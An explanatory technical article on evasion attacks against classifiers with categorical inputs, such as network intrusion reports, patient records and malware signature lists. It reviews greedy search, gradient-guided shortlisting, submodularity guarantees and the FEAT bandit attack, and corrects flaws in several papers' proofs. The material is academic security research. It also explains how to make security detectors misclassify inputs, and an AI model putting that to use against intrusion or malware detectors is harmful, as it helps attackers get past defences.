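# Evasion attacks on high-dimensional categorical inputs: efficient and domain-agnostic methods

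## Categorical inputs, evasion attacks and the size of the search

A classifier is a program, fitted to labelled examples, that sorts new inputs into classes such as spam and not spam. An evasion attack is a change to a trained classifier's input that causes a wrong prediction. Lei, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Discrete Adversarial Attacks and Submodular Optimization with Applications to Text Classification*, trace the subject back to 2004 and to emails crafted to get past early spam filters. Much of the later work concerned images, where an attacker can slightly change thousands of pixel values at once without a viewer noticing.

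Many classifiers take categorical features as inputs, such as the words of a review, the event logs of a network, the diagnosis codes in a patient's record or the signatures that a scanner finds in a program. Each feature takes one of a finite set of values that have no natural order. An attacker cannot change a diagnosis code by a small amount, and has to choose which features to change and what to change them to. There are soon too many combinations for a computer to try them all, so most attack methods for categorical data look for one that works by searching a tiny part of them.

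### An intrusion report as an input

One example of a categorical input is a report of an attempted network intrusion that consists of N = 20 event logs in time order. Each log is a feature whose value is one of M = 1,103 malicious actions, such as exploiting a known flaw in a particular web server. The actions are numbered arbitrarily, so action 500 is no closer to action 501 than to action 3. Wang, Han and colleagues (2020), in *Attackability Characterization of Adversarial Evasion Attack on Discrete Data*, collected 29,641 such sequences from 242,467 devices in one day. Bao, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Efficient and Domain-Agnostic Evasion Attack with High-dimensional Categorical Inputs*, trained a classifier on data of this form to sort reports into three threat levels: common, intermediate and urgent.

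A neural network operates on numbers, so the report is usually encoded as a table of binary indicators, with a row for each feature and a column for each value. The indicator b(i, j) is 1 if feature i takes value j, and 0 otherwise. The table for the intrusion report has 22,060 entries, 20 of which are ones. The network then represents each category by an embedding, which is a fixed list of numbers (70 per action in the data of Wang and colleagues).

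An attacker can edit the table in three ways. A substitution turns off one indicator and turns on another in the same row, which swaps one log for another and counts as one changed feature. An insertion turns on an indicator in a row that had none, and a deletion turns one off. The intrusion attacks use substitution. Bao and colleagues also attacked a malware detector whose input is a list of 5,000 yes-or-no signatures, so M = 2 and every change adds or removes a signature.

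The classifier returns a score for each class and predicts the class with the highest. Suppose a report is in truth urgent, and the scores are 0.60 for urgent, 0.25 for intermediate and 0.15 for common. The margin is the highest score of any wrong class minus the score of the correct one, here 0.25 − 0.60 = −0.35. If the attacker swaps two logs and the scores become 0.35, 0.45 and 0.20, the margin is +0.10 and the attack has succeeded. In general, for an input x with correct class y, the attacker looks for a changed input x′ that solves

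maximise [ max over c ≠ y of f_c(x′) ] − f_y(x′), where x′ differs from x in at most ε features.

Here f_c is the score of class c, and ε is the budget. Orsini, Bao and colleagues (2022) use this margin in *AdvCat* and stop as soon as it reaches zero, since any wrong class counts as a success.

Other papers define the objective slightly differently. In their formal definition, Bao and colleagues maximise only the score of a wrong class, while Wang and colleagues require the wrong class to reach a probability of 0.5 or 0.7. All of these objectives, including the margin, agree when there are two classes and the threshold is 0.5, but they can differ when there are three. For example, a wrong class with a score of 0.40 is predicted if the correct class scores 0.35, but not if it scores 0.45. The margin handles both cases correctly because it compares the two scores.

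### Why a small step followed by rounding can fail

The standard attack on images takes a small step along the gradient, the direction of pixel changes that raises the classifier's error fastest. With categorical inputs, an attacker can try shifting the embeddings in the same way, then replacing each shifted embedding with the nearest embedding of a real category.

A made-up example with one feature shows how rounding to the nearest category can defeat the attack. Suppose the embedding is a single number e, with the feature's current value at e = 0 and its only alternative at e = 3, and the margin is −0.1 + 0.2·e(2 − e). At e = 0 the margin is −0.1 and rising, so the attacker increases e. At e = 1 the margin is +0.1, which would be a success, but no category sits there, and rounding to the nearest one, at 0, restores the original input. A longer step to e = 1.6 also gives a margin just above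 zero, but it rounds to 3, where the margin is −0.7, further from a misclassification than the original input. Taking steps on the indicators themselves has the same problem, because no log has an indicator of 0.6 for one action and 0.4 for another.

Rounding can undo attacks even when the valid values have an order. In *Taking Care of The Discretization Problem*, Bu, Duan and colleagues (2019) analysed 35 methods for attacking image classifiers and found that almost all of them produce real-valued images. Some of these images stop fooling the network when they are converted to valid whole-number pixel values. Conversion can more easily undo an attack on categorical inputs, because two categories can have embeddings that lie far apart, whereas neighbouring pixel values are close together. Wang and colleagues point out that even synonyms can have distant embeddings, and that a gradient describes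 only the area close to the point where it is computed.

Lei and colleagues attacked a convolutional text classifier on three datasets, changing up to 20% of the words. Picking replacement words by the gradient's estimate of their effect succeeded on 12.8% of news articles, 3.4% of emails and 9.1% of Yelp reviews. A second method used the gradient only to shortlist words, then tried the actual replacements on the classifier. With the same replacement lists, it succeeded on 45.4%, 45.3% and 55.9%, respectively. Both methods chose among real words, so the experiment tests the gradient's estimate rather than rounding. The estimate predicted the effect of a full change poorly but was useful for shortlisting words. Later attacks build on this shortlisting. They let each indicator vary continuously between 0 and 1, compute the gradient, and keep only the L features where it is largest. This is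 gradient ranking, which the papers call orthogonal matching pursuit.

### What the attacker can see, and how to score an attack

An attacker can compute gradients only with white-box access, meaning access to the model itself. With score access, the attacker submits an input and reads the confidence for each class. With label-only access, the attacker sees only the predicted class. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (Dyrmishi, Djilani and colleagues, 2025), a review of 53 studies, groups the last two as "black-box" attacks and then separates them into score-based and decision-based (label-only) attacks. The difference is large because an attacker who reads scores can see that a change moved the margin from −0.35 to −0.30 and build on it, while one who sees only labels gets "urgent" until the attack succeeds. Orsini and colleagues describe their setting as black-box,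 but their methods use confidence scores, and they left the label-only case for later work.

An attacker without gradients can also train a surrogate, a separate model meant to behave like the target, and attack it with full access, hoping that the same attack works on the target. Orsini and colleagues exclude this approach because it requires training data and some knowledge of the target's design.

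The experiments repeatedly measure queries, runtime and success rate. A query is one evaluation of the classifier on one candidate input. Queries matter because an online service may limit them or notice a large number of them. But Bao and colleagues count only evaluations of the scores and leave out gradient computations, so their query counts make white-box methods look more efficient than they are. On the intrusion data, two of their white-box attacks needed 127 and 111 queries per report, but the first took seven times as long as the second. Runtime reflects that difference, but it also depends on the hardware and the code.

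The success rate is the share of tested inputs for which the attack changes the prediction within its budget and time limit. The rate depends on both limits. Wang and colleagues stopped most methods after 60 seconds and let one run for an hour, while Bao and colleagues allowed 1,000 seconds. The rate also depends on which inputs are tested. Dyrmishi and colleagues note that accuracy under attack equals one minus the success rate only if every attack starts from an input that the classifier got right. Otherwise, if a classifier errs on 10% of its inputs, those errors lower its accuracy under attack before the attacker changes anything.

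Attacks also differ in how much knowledge of the application they need. A domain-specific attack uses outside knowledge, often a list of permitted replacements. Lei and colleagues, for instance, allowed each word at most 15 paraphrases, which they screened for meaning and, on most of their data, for fluency. A domain-agnostic attack uses no such knowledge. In Orsini and colleagues' set-up, the classifier's owner replaces every category with an integer before handing over the test data, so the attacker does not know whether 17 stands for a word or a network command.

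Domain-specific rules take experts' time to write, each application needs its own, and nobody can yet write them for a kind of intrusion that no analyst has seen. An attack that doesn't use such rules avoids these problems, but it may produce an input that breaks a validity rule, a condition an input must meet to be possible at all. Wang and colleagues explicitly set aside whether altered malware would still run, and Orsini and colleagues let the owner add rules as a plug-in.

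A small budget also does not guarantee that the correct answer stays the same. Dyrmishi and colleagues give the example of a loan application in which "employed" becomes "unemployed". After that single change, a refusal may be the right decision. Similarly, if enough logs in the urgent intrusion report are swapped, it may no longer describe an urgent intrusion. Success rates from domain-agnostic attacks measure how easily the classifier's output changes, but determining how often the new output is wrong requires knowledge of the application.

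### Counting the candidates

If the attacker changes exactly k features, there are C(N, k) ways to choose them, where C(N, k) is the number of sets of k items out of N. Each chosen feature can take any of its M − 1 other values. The number of candidates is therefore

C(N, k) × (M − 1)ᵏ.

For the intrusion report with k = 5, this is 15,504 × 1,102⁵, or about 2.5 × 10¹⁹. (Bao and colleagues count 1,103 replacements for each log, but Wang and colleagues describe 1,103 possible actions, which leaves 1,102 besides the present one. Both counts give the same result to two digits.) Trying every combination at a million queries a second would take about 800,000 years. For the malware detector, Bao and colleagues used a budget of 14, and C(5,000, 14) is about 6.9 × 10⁴⁰. Including combinations with fewer changes adds less than one per cent to either figure.

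| Features changed | Intrusion report (N = 20, M = 1,103) | Malware report (N = 5,000, M = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22,040 | 5,000 |
| 2 | 2.3 × 10⁸ | 1.2 × 10⁷ |
| 5 | 2.5 × 10¹⁹ | 2.6 × 10¹⁶ |
| 14 | 1.5 × 10⁴⁷ | 6.9 × 10⁴⁰ |

The malware report has 250 times as many features but fewer candidates at equal budgets. Its reported candidate count is larger because its budget is larger.

Large N and large M also make different parts of the search difficult. For the malware report, the attack only has to choose which signatures to change, since each has only one other value. For the intrusion report, there are just 15,504 ways to choose five positions, but about 1.6 × 10¹⁵ ways to fill them in. *Greedy Attack and Gumbel Attack* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2018) describes an attack that first scores the positions and then looks for replacement values at the k best ones, which takes on the order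 of N + k·M queries. Counting only values that differ from the current one, the intrusion report needs 20 + 5 × 1,102 = 5,530 queries, nearly all of them to find values. The malware report needs 5,000 + 14 = 5,014, nearly all to score positions. A shortlist of promising features therefore greatly reduces the search when N is large, but does little when M is large. Both totals are far below the full counts because the attack never tries most combinations, so it can miss the good ones.

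### Is it an NP-hard knapsack problem?

A problem can have a huge number of candidate solutions and still be easy, so its hardness has to be shown separately. Twenty numbers have 2.4 × 10¹⁸ possible orders, but any computer can sort them almost instantly. Computer scientists call a problem NP-hard if a fast method for all its cases would also yield fast methods for a large family of problems for which nobody has found one.

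Bao and colleagues call the attack "intrinsically a NP-hard knapsack problem" and cite Wang and colleagues for it. Orsini and colleagues repeat the phrase. But Wang and colleagues wrote "NP-hard combinatorial optimization problem", and they neither mentioned a knapsack nor gave a proof.

The knapsack label does not fit well. In a knapsack problem, one packs items of known value and weight into a bag with a weight limit. The values add up, and the difficulty comes from the unequal weights. In the attack, every changed feature uses one unit of the budget. If the gains also added up, so that swapping log 7 raised the margin by the same amount whatever happened to the other logs, the attacker could easily solve the problem exactly by trying all 22,040 single changes, noting the best gain for each of the 20 logs and taking the five largest. With several wrong classes, the attacker would repeat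 the sort for each class and keep the best result. Lei and colleagues prove that the problem can be solved exactly in polynomial time when a gradient's linear estimate replaces the true score, because the gain from a set of changes is then the sum of the separate gains. The problem becomes a true knapsack problem only when changes use different amounts of the budget, as they can in tabular records.

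The attack is hard because features interact. Suppose a classifier rates a report urgent if either log 7 or log 12 shows a certain action, and both do. Changing either log alone gains nothing, but changing both flips the prediction. Ranking features by the gain from changing each one alone would therefore never find this pair.

The first proposition of Lei and colleagues is the hardness result that comes with a proof. They reduce the subset-sum problem to the attack. The subset-sum problem is to decide whether any selection from a given list of whole numbers adds up to exactly a target W. Each number becomes a feature, which contributes that number to a total if it is unchanged and zero if it is changed. The score depends on how close the total comes to W. An algorithm that always found the best attack would therefore also solve subset sum, which is a standard hard problem.

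The numbers 3, 5, 8 and 13 sum to 29, and an attacker wants to remove some of them so that the rest sum to 18. An attacker who always makes the best next change first removes the 13, which leaves 16, only 2 away from the target. Removing anything else moves the total further from 18, so this attacker gets stuck after one change and misses the exact solution, which is to remove the 3 and the 8.

In the printed proof, Lei and colleagues mistakenly define the score as the maximum of the squared distance to the target, but their argument requires the minimum. As printed, the one-dimensional problem they construct is easy, because it only requires making the total as large or as small as possible. Putting a minus sign in front of the distance fixes the argument. The score is then concave, so the proposition's claim that hardness holds "even for some convex" classifiers fits the distance better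 than the score.

With that repair the result is sound, but later papers apply it too broadly. The hardness does not depend on a large M, since one alternative value per feature is enough, or on a tight ε, since the budget can cover every feature. It does depend on numbers with many digits, because dynamic programming quickly solves subset sum when the whole numbers are small. Most importantly, the result is about the worst case: no fast method can be exact for every possible classifier unless subset sum turns out to be easy. It leaves open how hard a particular trained network is to attack. Exact answers are sometimes possible. *Evading classifiers in discrete domains with provable optimality guarantees* (2018) uses a graph search with white-box access to find adversarial examples of provably minimal cost.

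The intrusion data suggest that a real case can be much easier to attack than the worst case. Wang and colleagues ran a greedy search, which adds the best next change at each round, against a standard recurrent network. It succeeded on every report and needed one change on average. Bao and colleagues used a different classifier and measured how much its output moves when one feature changes. The average shift in confidence was above 0.5 for feature 19 and below 0.2 for every other feature. A wrong class that gains 0.5 in probability holds at least half of the total, so one change of that size is enough. For such reports the attacker needs to find only one good change among 22,040, and the figure of 2.5 × 10¹⁹ has little to do with the difficulty. Some reports are harder to attack, since a greedy search with five changes and 1,000 seconds still failed on a fifth of those that Bao and colleagues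 tested.

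## Greedy search guided by gradients

At each step, a greedy attack makes the single change that raises the margin most, given the changes already made. It stops when it succeeds or uses up its budget. In *Attackability Characterization of Adversarial Evasion Attack on Discrete Data*, Wang and colleagues study a thorough version of this search and a faster one that uses gradients to decide which changes to try. They also argue that both come within a known distance of the best possible attack.

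### Trying each change with every subset

A change here means giving one feature one particular new value, so the intrusion report offers 22,040 changes. Forward stepwise greedy search (FSGS) builds a set S of changes and adds one per round, but it doesn't have to apply all of them. The value of the set, g(S), is the highest margin the attacker can reach by applying any combination of the changes in S, including none. (Wang and colleagues use the score of a wrong class instead of the margin, but the search works the same way.)

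Suppose the first two rounds have put changes A and B into S. In the third round, FSGS tests each remaining change D alone, with A, with B, and with both. It then adds the change that gives the highest margin. Testing subsets of S lets the attack drop an early change that later ones have made useless, so the final input may contain fewer changes than there were rounds.

Each addition to S doubles the number of subsets, so round r takes about 2^(r−1) × 22,040 queries. Five rounds take about 683,000 queries in total, and fourteen take about 360 million. A simpler greedy search that keeps every earlier change needs only about 110,000 queries for five rounds. These counts are all far smaller than the 2.5 × 10¹⁹ combinations of five changes, but they are large for an attack on a single input.

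### Using gradients to choose what to try

*HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) avoided most of these queries by estimating the effect of each swap. It attacked a classifier that reads text one character at a time. The gradient gives a slope for every entry in the table of indicators. Replacing value a with value b turns one indicator off and another on, so the estimated gain is the slope at b minus the slope at a. In the intrusion report, if the current action in log 7 has a slope of 0.02 and another action has one of 0.15, the estimated gain from the swap is 0.13. One forward and one backward pass through the network give the estimates for all 22,040 swaps, whereas measuring the gains exactly takes a forward pass for each swap.

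HotFlip chooses a sequence of swaps by beam search, which keeps several promising partial attacks at each round instead of one. It recomputes the gradient after each swap and adds up the estimated gains. Ebrahimi and colleagues tested it on a classifier that sorts news articles into four topics, keeping ten partial attacks and changing at most 10% of the characters. The beam search fooled the classifier on more than 90% of articles, even when success required 0.9 confidence in the wrong topic. A greedy search did worse. When 0.5 confidence was enough, the beam search changed 4.18% of the characters on average. The median accuracy of human readers fell only from 87.49% on the original articles to 85.71% on the altered ones.

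Swapping whole words was much harder, because one word can reverse the meaning of a sentence. Ebrahimi and colleagues required each replacement to have a similar embedding and the same part of speech, among other rules. Under these rules, they could fool a sentiment classifier with one or two swaps on only 41 film reviews, 2% of those it had classified correctly. Researchers later applied gradient-guided token search to language models.

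In orthogonal matching pursuit-based greedy search (OMPGS), Wang and colleagues use the gradient only to shortlist changes. For every subset of S, each round applies the subset's changes, computes the gradient at the resulting input, and shortlists the L table entries with the largest slopes. It then tests the shortlisted changes on the classifier and adds the best one to S. With L = 10, five rounds take 31 gradient computations and 310 queries instead of 683,000. The work still doubles every round, so fourteen rounds take 16,383 gradient computations and about 164,000 queries. Bao and colleagues later designed their bandit search to avoid this doubling.

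The ranking uses the size of each slope and ignores its sign. This makes sense in the original orthogonal matching pursuit, a method for fitting linear models, because a chosen variable can have a positive or a negative coefficient. But when an indicator is off, an attacker can only turn it on. If its slope is steep and negative, turning it on will probably lower the margin, yet the attack still shortlists the change and uses queries to reject it. HotFlip's signed difference avoids these wasted queries.

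### How close greedy search comes to the best attack

Greedy search works well when changes have diminishing returns. A function g is submodular if a change never gains more when added to a larger set than when added to a smaller set inside it:

g(S ∪ {c}) − g(S) ≥ g(T ∪ {c}) − g(T), whenever T contains S and c is in neither.

For a submodular g that never falls as the set grows, greedy search always achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or 63%, of the best possible gain. Many useful functions are not submodular. Das and Kempe (2011), in *Submodular meets Spectral*, wanted to know why greedy search still does well at choosing variables for a linear regression. They introduced the submodularity ratio γ, which is the smallest value, over sets S and T with no change in common, of

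(sum of the gains from adding each change in T to S separately) ÷ (gain from adding all of T to S together).

For the guarantee, S ranges over all subsets of the set that greedy search selects, and T ranges over all sets of up to k changes, where k is the budget. The ratio is 1 if g is submodular and lower if some changes gain more together than separately. It can't exceed 1 because T can be a single change.

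The guarantee follows from γ in a few steps. At any round, adding all the changes of the best attack to S would close the gap between the greedy search's gain and the best gain. By the definition of γ, the separate gains from those changes add up to at least γ times the gap. There are at most k of them, so at least one gains γ/k of the gap, and greedy search picks a change that is at least as good. The gap therefore shrinks by a factor of 1 − γ/k or better in each round. After k rounds, at most e^(−γ) of it remains, so

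gain of greedy search ≥ (1 − e^(−γ)) × best possible gain.

The guaranteed share is 63% for γ = 1, 39% for γ = 0.5 and 10% for γ = 0.1. *Submodular Maximization Beyond Non-negativity* (2019) proves that no algorithm limited to a polynomial number of queries can guarantee a larger share for every function with a given γ. The guarantee can be higher when more is known about the function. *Guarantees for Greedy Maximization of Non-submodular Functions with Applications* (2017) adds a second number, the curvature, which measures how much a change's gain can shrink once other changes are in place. With γ = 0.5, the guaranteed share rises from 39% towards 50% as the curvature falls from 1 to 0.

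Greedy search can fail when two changes help only as a pair. Suppose the margin starts at −0.4. Changing A or B alone lowers it to −0.5, but changing both raises it to +0.2. Changing C alone raises it to −0.3, and C has the same effect regardless of A and B. With a budget of two changes, the best attack is A and B. Greedy search takes C first. Adding A or B would then lower the margin to −0.4, so the search ends at −0.3 and fails.

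In this example, A and B each gain zero separately, because g lets the attacker leave out a harmful change, but together they gain 0.6. The ratio for the pair is 0 ÷ 0.6 = 0, so the guarantee is also zero. A beam search that kept two partial attacks would keep C and either A or B, and then find the pair. But with 22,040 possible changes, many others might score above −0.5 and push both A and B out of the beam.

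### How smoothness limits γ

Trying every pair of sets to measure γ is infeasible, so Wang and colleagues try to bound it using the shape of the classifier's output. They build on *Restricted Strong Convexity Implies Weak Submodularity* (Elenberg, Khanna and colleagues, 2016), which studies how to choose variables for statistical models. If the score always curves downwards, with its slope falling by at least c_min and at most c_max for each unit moved in any direction, then γ is at least c_min/c_max. The minimum curvature limits how much several variables can raise the score together, while the maximum ensures that the slope doesn't vanish before each variable has raised the score by some amount alone.

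Wang and colleagues extend this bound to scores that also curve upwards, as those of neural networks do. Upward curvature lets changes reinforce one another, so the more there is, the lower the bound on γ. The intuition is sound, but their theorem doesn't hold as stated. Elenberg and colleagues choose a real-valued coefficient for each variable, so they can take a small step where a full one would overshoot, whereas an attacker can only turn an indicator fully on or off.

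The example with A and B shows the problem. Let a and b be the indicators of the two changes, and let the margin be

−0.4 + 0.4(a + b) − 0.5(a² + b²) + 0.8ab.

This gives −0.5 when only one indicator is on and +0.2 when both are. The function is smooth and always curves downwards, with c_min = 0.2 and c_max = 1.8, so the theorem gives γ ≥ 0.11, but the true value for on-off changes is 0. The guarantee also fails. If C gained only 0.01, greedy search would get less than 2% of the best gain, rather than the 10% or more guaranteed for γ = 0.11. The gradient is misleading too, because both slopes start at +0.4 although either change alone lowers the margin.

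The analysis of recurrent networks, which read an input one step at a time, has a similar flaw. Wang and colleagues derive a lower bound on γ from the gradient and the number of changes, k. For a network with sigmoid activations whose gradient has a single non-zero entry, equal to 1, their formula gives k²/24. This bound exceeds 1 when k is 5 or more, but γ cannot exceed 1. The bound also rises with k, although γ cannot rise, because a larger k means taking the minimum over more sets.

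They also claim that γ reaches 1 if all the network's parameters are positive. But c_min/c_max is never above 1, and Elenberg and colleagues say that their method cannot prove full submodularity.

### Why full submodularity needs non-negative weights

Lei and colleagues arrived at full submodularity differently, by looking at how particular networks combine words. In a convolutional text classifier, each filter computes a value for every window of a few words, and the network keeps only the largest. Suppose a filter's largest value is 0.2, one replacement word would raise it to 0.6, and another elsewhere in the text would raise it to 0.5. After the first replacement, the second adds nothing, so the gains diminish. A sum of such filters with non-negative weights keeps this property.

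A negative output weight reverses the pattern of diminishing returns. The attacker then gains by lowering the filter's largest value, and if two windows share that value, the attacker must lower both to gain anything, just as they must change both logs if either one alone makes a report urgent. Lei and colleagues therefore require non-negative output weights and allow only replacements that never lower a filter's value. They also assume that the windows don't overlap. A second theorem covers recurrent networks with a single hidden unit, positive weights and an activation function that rises ever more slowly.

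The theorem on convolutional networks holds when each window covers a single word and each word has one possible replacement. It can fail when a window covers two words. Suppose a filter's largest value is 1, from one window, and its value on another window, which covers two words, is 0. If replacing either of those words adds 0.8 to the second window's value, one replacement leaves the largest value at 1, but both together raise it to 1.6. The separate gains are 0 and the joint gain is 0.6, so γ is 0.

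The theorem can also fail with single-word windows if a word has two possible replacements. Suppose three filters, P, Q and R, are each worth one point once raised. Word 1 can raise P and word 2 can raise Q. Word 3 has two replacements, one that raises both P and Q and one that raises R. Changing word 3 alone earns two points. Also allowing a change to either word 1 or word 2 still earns only two, but allowing changes to both earns three, because word 3 can then raise R. The separate gains are 0 and the joint gain is 1, so γ is again 0. The printed proof fails in the first case because it treats a window of several words as one word, and in the second because it treats the difference between two maxima as the maximum of the differences.

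The theorems also don't apply to the networks that Lei and colleagues attacked. Their recurrent network had 512 hidden units instead of the one the theorem assumes, and their convolutional network used dropout (randomly switching off parts of the network), which the theorem excludes.

### What a known γ would and would not guarantee

Even a correct bound would be hard to use on a deployed network. *Greed is Still Good* (2018) proves that, for some functions, no algorithm can compute γ in polynomial time from queries alone. Because γ is a minimum, one pair among 22,040 changes can also bring it to zero, even if the best attack uses neither change. A low γ therefore doesn't show that greedy search will do badly on a particular input.

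Greedy search can also achieve a large share of the best possible gain without causing a misclassification. In the example with A and B, the margin starts at −0.4 and the best attack raises it by 0.6. Even if γ were 1, the bound would guarantee greedy search a gain of only 0.38. A gain of that size would leave the margin at −0.02, so the classifier would still be right. From the same starting margin, the bound guarantees success only if the best attack reaches a margin of at least +0.23 when γ = 1, or +0.62 when γ = 0.5.

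More rounds can help if the attacker can make more changes. Elenberg and colleagues show that r rounds of greedy search achieve at least 1 − e^(−γr/k) of the largest gain possible with k changes. With γ = 0.5, ten greedy changes achieve at least 63% of the gain from the best five, provided that γ is still 0.5 for the larger sets.

The guarantee also assumes that the only limit is the total number of changes. An application might add a matroid constraint, such as "at most one changed diagnosis code per visit". According to *On Maximizing a Weakly Submodular Function over a Matroid Constraint* (2026), γ alone then gives no constant guarantee, and getting one requires further restrictions or a better algorithm.

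### The attacks on intrusion reports and health records

Wang and colleagues tested the methods on two data sets. For the intrusion data, they trained a classifier to predict whether an attacker's next step would be one of two especially dangerous actions or something else, and they attacked 1,000 reports. The other data set contains the medical histories of 7,314 patients, with up to 200 visits each and 4,130 possible diagnosis codes per visit. The classifier for this data set predicts heart failure, and the attacker can add or remove a code at any visit, which allows up to 826,000 changes. The researchers attacked 500 of these records.

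Both classifiers were long short-term memory networks (LSTMs), a kind of recurrent network. Wang and colleagues compared FSGS and OMPGS with three other attacks. One draws its shortlist of changes at random. Another ranks changes by gradient but picks from the shortlist at random. The third, from Lei and colleagues, tries all combinations of the shortlisted changes. Each attack had 60 seconds per input, except FSGS, which had an hour. The table gives the success rate and the average number of changes when success required a wrong class to reach a probability of 0.5.

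| Attack | Shortlist size | Intrusion reports | Health records |
|---|---|---|---|
| FSGS | none | 100%, 1.00 changes | 100%, 1.00 changes |
| OMPGS | 10 | 98%, 1.52 | 98%, 1.82 |
| Gradient shortlist, random pick | 10 | 96%, 3.37 | 97%, 2.91 |
| Lei and colleagues | 10 | 100%, 3.86 | 98%, 6.35 |
| Lei and colleagues | 2 | 100%, 1.51 | 98%, 3.06 |
| Random shortlist | 10 | 89%, 1.72 | 25%, 3.63 |

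The value of the gradient is clearest on the health records. A random shortlist of ten, drawn from hundreds of thousands of possible changes, almost never includes a useful one, and the attack using random shortlists succeeded on only a quarter of the records. On the intrusion reports, the same attack succeeded 89% of the time, so many different changes must fool that classifier.

Wang and colleagues conclude that OMPGS makes fewer changes than the method of Lei and colleagues, but this depends on the shortlist size. That method picks the highest-scoring combination even if a smaller one would already succeed, so a longer shortlist leads to more changes. With a shortlist of two, it did as well on the intrusion reports as OMPGS did with ten. On the health records, OMPGS still did clearly better.

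The experiments provide little evidence about how well greedy search combines changes, because FSGS rarely needed a second round. It averaged between 1.00 and 1.20 changes across all the classifiers and both probability thresholds. Most of its computation went into the first pass over all the possible changes, and the doubling in later rounds added little. OMPGS often needed a second change because its shortlist had left out the single change that would have been enough.

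Lei and colleagues allowed only paraphrases, which made their task harder. On their convolutional classifier, a greedy search that replaced one word at a time succeeded on 28.4% of news articles, 24.9% of emails and 45.0% of Yelp reviews. Their method, which shortlisted five words at a time, beat it by 11 to 20 percentage points in about a quarter of the time. Trying words together can find pairs that a one-at-a-time search misses, but Lei and colleagues point to the 5% dropout that the classifier still used during the attack, because this randomness could hide the small effect of a single word.

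Wang and colleagues also tested whether a network with positive weights is easier to attack, as their theory predicts. Against such a network, OMPGS needed 1.01 changes instead of 1.52 on the intrusion reports, and 1.47 instead of 1.82 on the health records. Requiring positive weights lowered accuracy from 96.0% to 88.7% on the intrusion data but hardly affected it on the health data.

However, FSGS needed only one change per health record with or without the constraint, so positive weights made good changes easier to find using the gradient but did not reduce the number of changes an attack needed. Wang and colleagues made a third network less smooth by replacing strongly negative weights with random positive ones. On this network, OMPGS needed more changes on the health records (3.06) but slightly fewer on the intrusion reports (1.40), where the theory had predicted more.

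## FEAT: choosing features to change as a bandit problem

FEAT (Fast and Effective Adversarial aTtack), the method of Bao and colleagues, records how well changing each feature has worked and uses that record to choose the next change. A greedy attack instead measures its candidates again after every change, without using earlier measurements. FEAT's rule for choosing comes from the multi-armed bandit, a well-studied problem about gambling on slot machines.

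### Slot machines and confidence bounds

In a multi-armed bandit problem, a gambler must repeatedly choose which of several slot machines, called arms, to play without knowing their average payouts, or rewards. The arm that has paid best so far is a sensible choice, but a better one may have paid less by chance. *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi, 2012) traces the problem back to clinical trials in the 1930s, where a doctor must choose a treatment for each new patient while still learning which one works. The basic theory assumes that an arm's rewards are independent draws from a fixed distribution.

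Researchers judge a strategy by its regret, which is the amount it loses compared with playing the best arm every time. If the best arm pays 0.8 on average and another pays 0.7, each play of the worse arm costs 0.1. Over T plays,

expected regret = sum over all arms l of Δ_l × (expected number of plays of arm l),

where Δ_l is the gap between the average reward of the best arm and that of arm l.

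The upper confidence bound (UCB) rule adds a bonus to each arm's observed average to allow for error, and plays the arm with the highest total. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the bonus is large enough for the arm's true average to lie below the total with high probability. The bonus shrinks as the arm gets more trials, so an arm with a poor average keeps a high total only while it has had few trials. If the reward distributions stay fixed, the regret under UCB grows only with the logarithm of T.

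In the simplest version, the bonus depends only on the number of trials. Audibert, Munos and Szepesvári (2007), in *Tuning Bandit Algorithms in Stochastic Environments*, analysed UCB-V, which also uses the observed variance of the rewards. An arm whose rewards vary little needs few trials, so its bonus can be smaller. FEAT uses a form of UCB-V.

### The steps of the attack

Each feature is an arm. In the intrusion report, the arms are the 20 logs, and playing log 7 means replacing its action and reading the classifier's scores. The attacker sets the budget ε, a time limit, the number of features to shortlist (L) and the number of bandit rounds (τ). Starting from the original input, FEAT repeats the following pass:

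1. Compute the gradient at the current input and rank the features by its size.
2. Keep the top L features.
3. Try changing each of them once, and record the reward.
4. For τ rounds, work out a UCB score for each shortlisted feature, change the feature with the highest score, and keep that change.
5. Start again from step 1 with new records, unless the budget or the time has run out.

The gradient ranking limits the computation in step 3. A UCB rule has to try every arm once before it can compare them, which would mean testing all 22,040 single changes for the intrusion report. Bao and colleagues also built FEAT-B, a variant without gradients that picks L features at random at the start instead of ranking them.

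The reward for changing a feature is the resulting margin plus 1. Scores lie between 0 and 1, so the margin lies between −1 and 1 and the reward between 0 and 2. The attack succeeds when the reward reaches 1. If changing log 7 moves the margin from −0.35 to −0.20, its reward is 0.80.

This definition is from the appendix. The formula in the main text subtracts the correct class's score on the original input instead of its score on the changed one, so a successful attack can get a reward below 1. In the earlier example, two swaps brought an urgent report's margin to +0.10, which means the classifier got it wrong. The appendix's formula gives a reward of 1.10, while the main text's gives 0.45 − 0.60 + 1 = 0.85.

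The printed pseudocode also needs repair before anyone could run it. It has no check for success, so it would keep changing features until the budget or time ran out. In the preprint, a new pass starts only if the attack has changed fewer than ε features. The published version relaxes this to "at most ε". With a budget of ε = 6 and τ = 2, the preprint's attack stops after three passes and six changes, while the published one can start a fourth pass and make eight changes.

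### The three-part score

The UCB score of a feature in FEAT is

mean reward + √(α × variance × log t ÷ trials) + log t ÷ trials.

Here "trials" is the number of times the attack has tried this feature, t is the number of trials of all features together, the logarithm is natural, and α is a constant that the attacker chooses. The square root is the variance bonus, and log t ÷ trials is the count bonus. (Bao and colleagues print the mean and variance as sums divided by t, but a feature's own number of trials is the right divisor, as in UCB-V.)

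Suppose the shortlist has two features, and in six trials the attack has tried feature A four times and feature B twice. With α = 2 and log 6 ≈ 1.79, the scores are as follows.

| | Feature A | Feature B |
|---|---|---|
| Trials | 4 | 2 |
| Variance of rewards | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| Mean reward | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Variance bonus | 0.09 | 0.27 |
| Count bonus | 0.45 | 0.90 |
| Score | 1.14 | 1.66 |

FEAT chooses B, although A has the higher mean. The count bonus makes up 83% of A's total bonus and 77% of B's. Bao and colleagues say α balances exploration against exploitation, but it affects only the variance bonus. With α = 0, A would score 1.05 and B 1.40, so FEAT would still choose B.

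According to *A Comparative Analysis on the Performance of Upper Confidence Bound Algorithms* (2026), the count bonus in UCB-V compensates for errors in the estimated variance, which is unreliable after a few trials. After a single trial the observed variance is zero, so without the count bonus, one unlucky reward could keep the algorithm from trying a good arm again for a long time.

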